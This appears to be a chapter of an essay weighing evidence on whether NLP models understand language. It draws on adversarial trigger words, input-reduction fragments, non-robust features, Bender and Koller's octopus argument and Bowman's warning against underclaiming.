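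*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) repeats the experiment on SNLI and includes randomly chosen triggers as a baseline. One of these, "sisters", lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%. If almost any unexpected noun can do this, the association between a word and a label can't be the whole explanation. A premise about a man outdoors doesn't entail anything about sisters, so a model that rejects entailment may be responding reasonably to new information. Accuracy counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as wrong, so it can't distinguish this response from a false contradiction. The 99.43% that Wallace and colleagues report is more convincing because it counts only contradictions.

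The best triggers had much less effect on pairs that were contradictions to begin with, lowering accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models' main cue for entailment is the overlap between the two sentences, which a single fixed word can't increase. Results on HANS also suggest that models rely on this cue.

*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that a model became more resistant to trigger words after further training on examples that spread those words evenly across the three labels, so that "nobody" no longer predicted contradiction. This fits the view that the words had gained their influence by appearing more often with some labels than others in SNLI, but the training could also have taught the model to ignore a stray word at the start of a sentence.

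## Do these results show that the models lack understanding?

Tests with trigger words and overlapping sentences show that some models gave a single cue too much weight. Researchers sometimes take such failures as evidence that the models don't understand language at all. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, quotes one paper that uses results on specially filtered test data to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on language models. (Bowman also led the team that built SNLI.) When the evidence consists of fragments, the argument has four steps:

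1. The model gives the same answer to the fragment as to the full text.
2. The fragment lacks information that a competent reader needs.
3. So the model's answer to the full text does not come from that information.
4. So the model does not understand the text.

The Super Bowl question is fairly good evidence for the first three, and most fragments are weaker evidence. DrQA answered "Stanford University" whether or not the question included "Broncos", the word a reader needs to tell the two teams apart. Because only that word was missing, the word probably contributed little to DrQA's answer to the full question. Whether DrQA therefore failed to understand the question depends on what "understand" means.

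### The same answer for different reasons

The first step is true of input reduction's fragments by design, because the procedure searches for words that keep the answer. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun, without such a search, LLMs lost some but not all of their performance. So for LLMs, the first step holds for many inputs but also fails for many.

It is harder to infer that the same answer comes from the same source. A word can be enough for an answer without being what the model relies on when it has the full text, just as someone who recognises a friend's voice on the phone doesn't ignore the friend's face when they meet. When Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises to change the correct label, RoBERTa usually switched to the new label, even though the hypothesis alone had been enough to predict the old one. The third step may well be true for the pairs it got wrong,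 but a fragment can't show which pairs those are.

### Patterns that people can't use

The second step is ambiguous, because a fragment that people can't use can still contain information about the right answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* with adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

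They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of min_δ y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful feature that isn't robust helps a network classify ordinary images, but changes too small for people to see can reverse it.

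To find out how much such features contribute, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each training photo in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They altered each photo slightly until a standard network assigned it to the new class, then gave it that label. To a person, the altered photos look ordinary but have the wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on them classified 63.3% of normal test photos correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

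In a second version, the new class depended on the old one, so all the dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that learned from what people can see would then give wrong answers, but this one still classified 43.7% of the test photos correctly. Those photos were unaltered, which avoids the main weakness of the sparse-pixel experiment by Carter, Jain and colleagues, where a trained network had also selected the pixels of the test images. Patterns that people don't notice evidently carry information about the real classes.

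Fragments that help a model predict answers don't necessarily amount to knowledge. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) points out that a pattern can be an artefact, which is neither noise nor a feature of the thing under study. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps a viewer work out where the light was, but the lens produced it and the scene contained no such shape. Buckner also warns against dismissing whatever people can't perceive, since some birds see real differences in plumage that are invisible to us.

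One test Buckner proposes is to look for the same pattern with several methods, because an artefact of one method is unlikely to appear in the others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports such a test, comparing how useful features are across four ways of training a network. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues' earlier figures, for the labelling task alone, were almost equal, at 0.854 and 0.823. Taking the worst result is a strict standard, but the gap suggests that non-robust features are much less useful outside the labelling task.

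The link between "sleeping" and contradiction in SNLI is also a real pattern, and a classifier that learns it does better on new SNLI pairs. But the pattern comes from how crowdworkers followed an instruction. If the premise is "A man is dozing on a bench", the hypothesis "The man is sleeping" follows, however often the word occurs in contradictions. Learning the pattern therefore doesn't help a model work out what follows from a premise.

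Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, suggest that a system may use patterns nobody knew about, as long as competent people would accept them as relevant on learning of them. Experts would call it a discovery if a system predicted patients' health from unknown interactions between drugs, but not if it used the release dates of Marvel films. The fragment "sleeping" is more like the film dates. But some fragments contain just what a reader needs, such as "blue", which is left over from a hypothesis about a man whose shirt is black in the premise and easily meets this standard.

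### Form without meaning

The case against understanding doesn't have to rest on fragments. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

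M ⊆ E × I

E contains expressions, I contains the things speakers intend to communicate, and each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to an intent it can evoke. Understanding e means recovering i. A model trained only on text receives expressions but not intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn from its training data how the two are paired.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is a story about two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns how one of them tends to reply, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult, "Cool idea, great job!" is a good enough reply. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because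 it has never connected words such as "stick" with objects. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

They also reject the idea that children learn language just by hearing it. For example, Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn a new word from someone attending to the same object as they are, but not from a voice behind a screen.

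If this argument is right, the results on fragments hardly matter. A text-only model that answered every whole question correctly and rejected every broken one would still, by this definition, understand nothing. The argument also leaves out DrQA. Bender and Koller say it doesn't apply to systems trained on reading-comprehension datasets, because these specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, and so contain more than form. For entailment labels they leave the matter open. (They do cite the HANS results as a reason to suspect that such systems often learn quirks of the data instead.)

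The argument also applies only partly to current LLMs. Many learn from images, and developers train reasoning models with rewards for answers that a program can check. Bender and Koller accept that photos paired with text could teach a system some meaning, and that unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the right outputs, could do the same for code, at least if developers had equipped the system to interpret them. Rewards for correct code seem to provide a similar signal.

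Bowman finds the argument convincing under this definition of meaning, but says that no prediction follows from it about tasks carried out entirely in language. A translation system could build a rich internal model of the world from text and still count as having no access to meaning. Bender and Koller do, however, predict that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep saying new things and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. The weak point is the assumption that the octopus can only memorise, since a system that had worked out general rules from the messages could answer some questions it had never come across.

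### What a competent reader would have to do

Ray Choudhury and colleagues set a standard that is easier to test. They think "understanding" is a misleading word for what current systems do, and define human-level competence at a task instead. A system has it if it

- performs the task correctly
- relies mainly on information that a competent speaker would also find relevant
- does so consistently when the inputs change in ways that wouldn't trouble such a speaker.

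This gives fragments a clear role, because a model that ignores "Broncos" fails the second condition. But the conditions apply to one task at a time, so a model that fails them on SQuAD might still meet them in other uses of language.

The researchers tested five fine-tuned encoders on two skills, making comparisons and working out whom a word such as "he" refers to. One comparison question was "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?" The films date from 2003 and 1932, respectively. Replacing "earlier" with "later" reverses the answer, so a model that ignored the word would get one version wrong. A harder version reversed the question with comparison words that had not occurred in training. For 100 of the questions about whom a word refers to, the researchers added a sentence about another person that changed the answer. The table gives F1 scores.

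| Model | Comparison, original | Reversed, familiar word | Reversed, unfamiliar word | Reference, original | Reference, answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

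All but the smallest model adjusted their answers when "earlier" was changed to "later", so they used the word a reader needs. With unfamiliar words, BERT-base's score fell to 58.1, not far above the 50 or so it would get by picking one of the two films at random. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models had learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparison. That seems too harsh for RoBERTa-large, which scored 77.2 and often handled words it had not seen in these questions.

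The second condition was hard to check directly. The researchers measured each word's importance in two standard ways, by masking it and by a method based on gradients, and scored how well each measure agreed with the results of changing the question. On comparisons, agreement for the masking method was 16.3% for BERT-small and 67.0% for RoBERTa-large. For the gradient method it was 86.3% and 33.8%. The larger model therefore seemed to read more sensibly than the smaller one when judged by masking, but less sensibly when judged by gradients.

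### Having a shortcut and an ability at once

A model can use cues when they are present and still be able to label pairs correctly without them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say that understanding an MNLI pair is sufficient for the right label, but often not necessary. Eight LLMs that had benefited from MNLI-style cues also labelled 93% to 98% of the researchers' new cue-free pairs correctly. The hypotheses alone revealed little about the labels, so the LLMs must have used something about how the two sentences relate. This could still be fairly crude, such as the number of words the sentences share, because the instructions mainly ruled out cues in the hypothesis.

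A network can contain two competing methods for the same task. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes experiments with networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network had formed a general method for adding, but memorised answers interfered with it and hurt performance on new sums until further training removed them. A fragment might likewise trigger a crude association in a model that would process the whole sentence more carefully. This is only a possibility for DrQA and BiMPM, because nobody looked for separate mechanisms in them.

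A correct answer to an incomplete input can also be a sign of ability. Balepur and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes work out a missing question from the answer choices. This takes more reasoning than answering the question would.

### How people read

The four-step argument compares models with a reader who takes in every relevant word, but people often don't. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and they call the wider habit of settling for a rough interpretation that usually works "good-enough" processing. Ray Choudhury and colleagues note that people skim to save effort, and that superficial cues can mislead even capable students.

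The Moses illusion resembles the mistakes of the models that Jia and Liang misled by changing "ABC" to "NBC". In both cases, people or models accept a name of the right general kind without checking it. Nobody concludes from the illusion that people can't understand questions, though, because people recognise the mistake as soon as someone points out the name. DrQA couldn't reread a question more carefully, so the comparison is a weaker defence of DrQA than of an LLM that can reason before answering.

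In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology to such cases. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does in a particular situation. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so the dropping probably reflects poor control of their hands. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, to sign. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar.

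One such obstacle for machines is that they must choose from a set of permitted answers. DrQA had to pick a span and BiMPM a label, whereas a person who is asked "did" can say that it isn't a question. One remedy is to put people under the same constraint, which Buckner reports Zhou and Firestone did in 2019 with images that look like nonsense. When people had to choose which label a computer would give, they beat chance on most of the images. Feng and colleagues' crowdworkers also had to label fragments, and they did much better than guessing on contradictions but worse on entailment pairs. Forced choice therefore explains some but not all of the difference between people and models.

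Another difference is that BiMPM had learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled SNLI pairs, and the crowdworkers presumably had not. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study with the opposite imbalance, in which people got instructions, practice and feedback on complicated sentences but LLMs got no examples. When the LLMs were given a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better. A similar correction for fragments would train people on SNLI, with feedback, before showing them the leftover words. They might well learn to answer "contradiction" when they see "sleeping", but this would not mean that they had stopped understanding English.

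These comparisons explain why a model answers a fragment, but not why its confidence is so high. Being forced to choose an answer also can't explain why many LLMs accept nonsensical questions when they can reply in their own words.

Comparisons between models and people can also overestimate people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines and animals against an inflated idea of human ability. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use a case study to show how a human point of view can distort the interpretation of such experiments. Feng and colleagues' crowdworkers chose the dataset's label for little more than half of the neutral SNLI pairs, even when the pairs were intact. A model that disagrees with the dataset on a neutral pair may therefore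 do no worse than a typical reader.

Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", their term for treating any method that people don't use as a lack of ability. A model that adds numbers correctly by such a method can still add, provided the method is general and robust. DrQA's method on the Super Bowl question is poor whether or not people would use it, because it gives little weight to "Broncos" and so can't reliably tell the teams apart.

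### Old failures and new systems

Bowman's main complaint is that researchers cite the failures of old systems as if they were facts about new ones. Jia and Liang's 2017 study of misleading sentences came before pre-trained models such as BERT, yet a later paper cited it in support of a claim about "current deep learning systems". Bowman compares the best SQuAD model from that study with two later ones (F1 scores):

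| Model | Year | Normal SQuAD | Most damaging added sentence | Added sentence chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The loss from the most damaging sentence fell from 42 points in 2017 to 20 by 2019. The weakness remained, but by then the 2017 figure greatly overstated it.

Careful analysis takes time, so it is easy to judge current models by the failures of older ones. Of ten papers on pre-trained models that Bowman sampled from a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. A review of the literature will therefore tend to set the successes of the newest systems beside the failures of older ones. Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best current ones, and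 whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

By this rule, anyone who cites the 2018 fragments should add that the models were mostly recurrent networks, that the search showed them at their worst, and that they were far less capable than today's systems. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximate computation, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*.

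The leftover "did" is no evidence that a model reads questions carelessly, although success in mathematics doesn't prove that it reads every question carefully. Claims about newer models should be based on tests of those models. Longpre and colleagues found that BERT and XLNet also kept their answers when given fragments that people mostly couldn't use, so the effect persisted in at least one later generation of models. For LLMs, the closest equivalent is the noun-deletion results, which vary widely between datasets.

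Bowman gives a similar warning about tests such as ANLI, whose writers looked for examples that a particular model got wrong. The same method could produce a test on which a careful person scored zero, because people disagree about many labels. A low score on such a test is therefore partly a result of how the examples were chosen, at least for the model the writers were trying to fool and others like it.

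Bowman argues that understating what models can do causes practical problems. A company that sees its system working has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may ignore their warnings about bias too. Understatement also leaves people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

### Degrees, kinds and evidence

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat understanding as a matter of degree. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that teachers do the same when they say a pupil partly understands something. The results on comparison fit this view, since most encoders handled "earlier" and "later" well and unfamiliar words less well.

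Understanding also comes in different kinds. Bender and Koller ask whether a system connects words with things outside language. Ray Choudhury and colleagues ask whether it answers from the right information and keeps doing so when the wording changes. An LLM trained only on text might answer many questions this way without ever having encountered anything the words refer to.

Bender and Koller would look for evidence of understanding in tasks that link language to something else, such as counting the jumping dogs in a photo or running a program. A system that learned to do these from text or code alone would be a counterexample to their claim. Success at tasks within language might not persuade them. They suggest that if text-only training produced translations as good as those from systems trained on translated sentences, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.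 Since they could say the same of any other task within language, this part of the dispute is largely about the definition of understanding.

Defenders of the models can also say what evidence would change their minds. For Firestone, a failure that remains after the obstacles are removed is evidence of a missing ability, as it was for Nim. Millière and Rathkopf count a lack of computation as one of these obstacles. They gave one model a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. With few processing steps, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, and with more steps it correctly favoured "glow sticks". They would also want to know whether the network contains a general method but something else suppresses its output.

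One reading-comprehension experiment could meet both sides' demands. Researchers would give a current model the whole Super Bowl passage, time to reason and permission to object. They would ask where each team practised, in familiar and unusual words, and then ask again without naming the team. A model that gave the right place each time, and asked which team they meant when none was named, would come close to meeting Ray Choudhury and colleagues' conditions for questions of this kind. If it kept answering "Stanford University" whichever team they named, neither a forced choice nor a lack of time could explain the failure.
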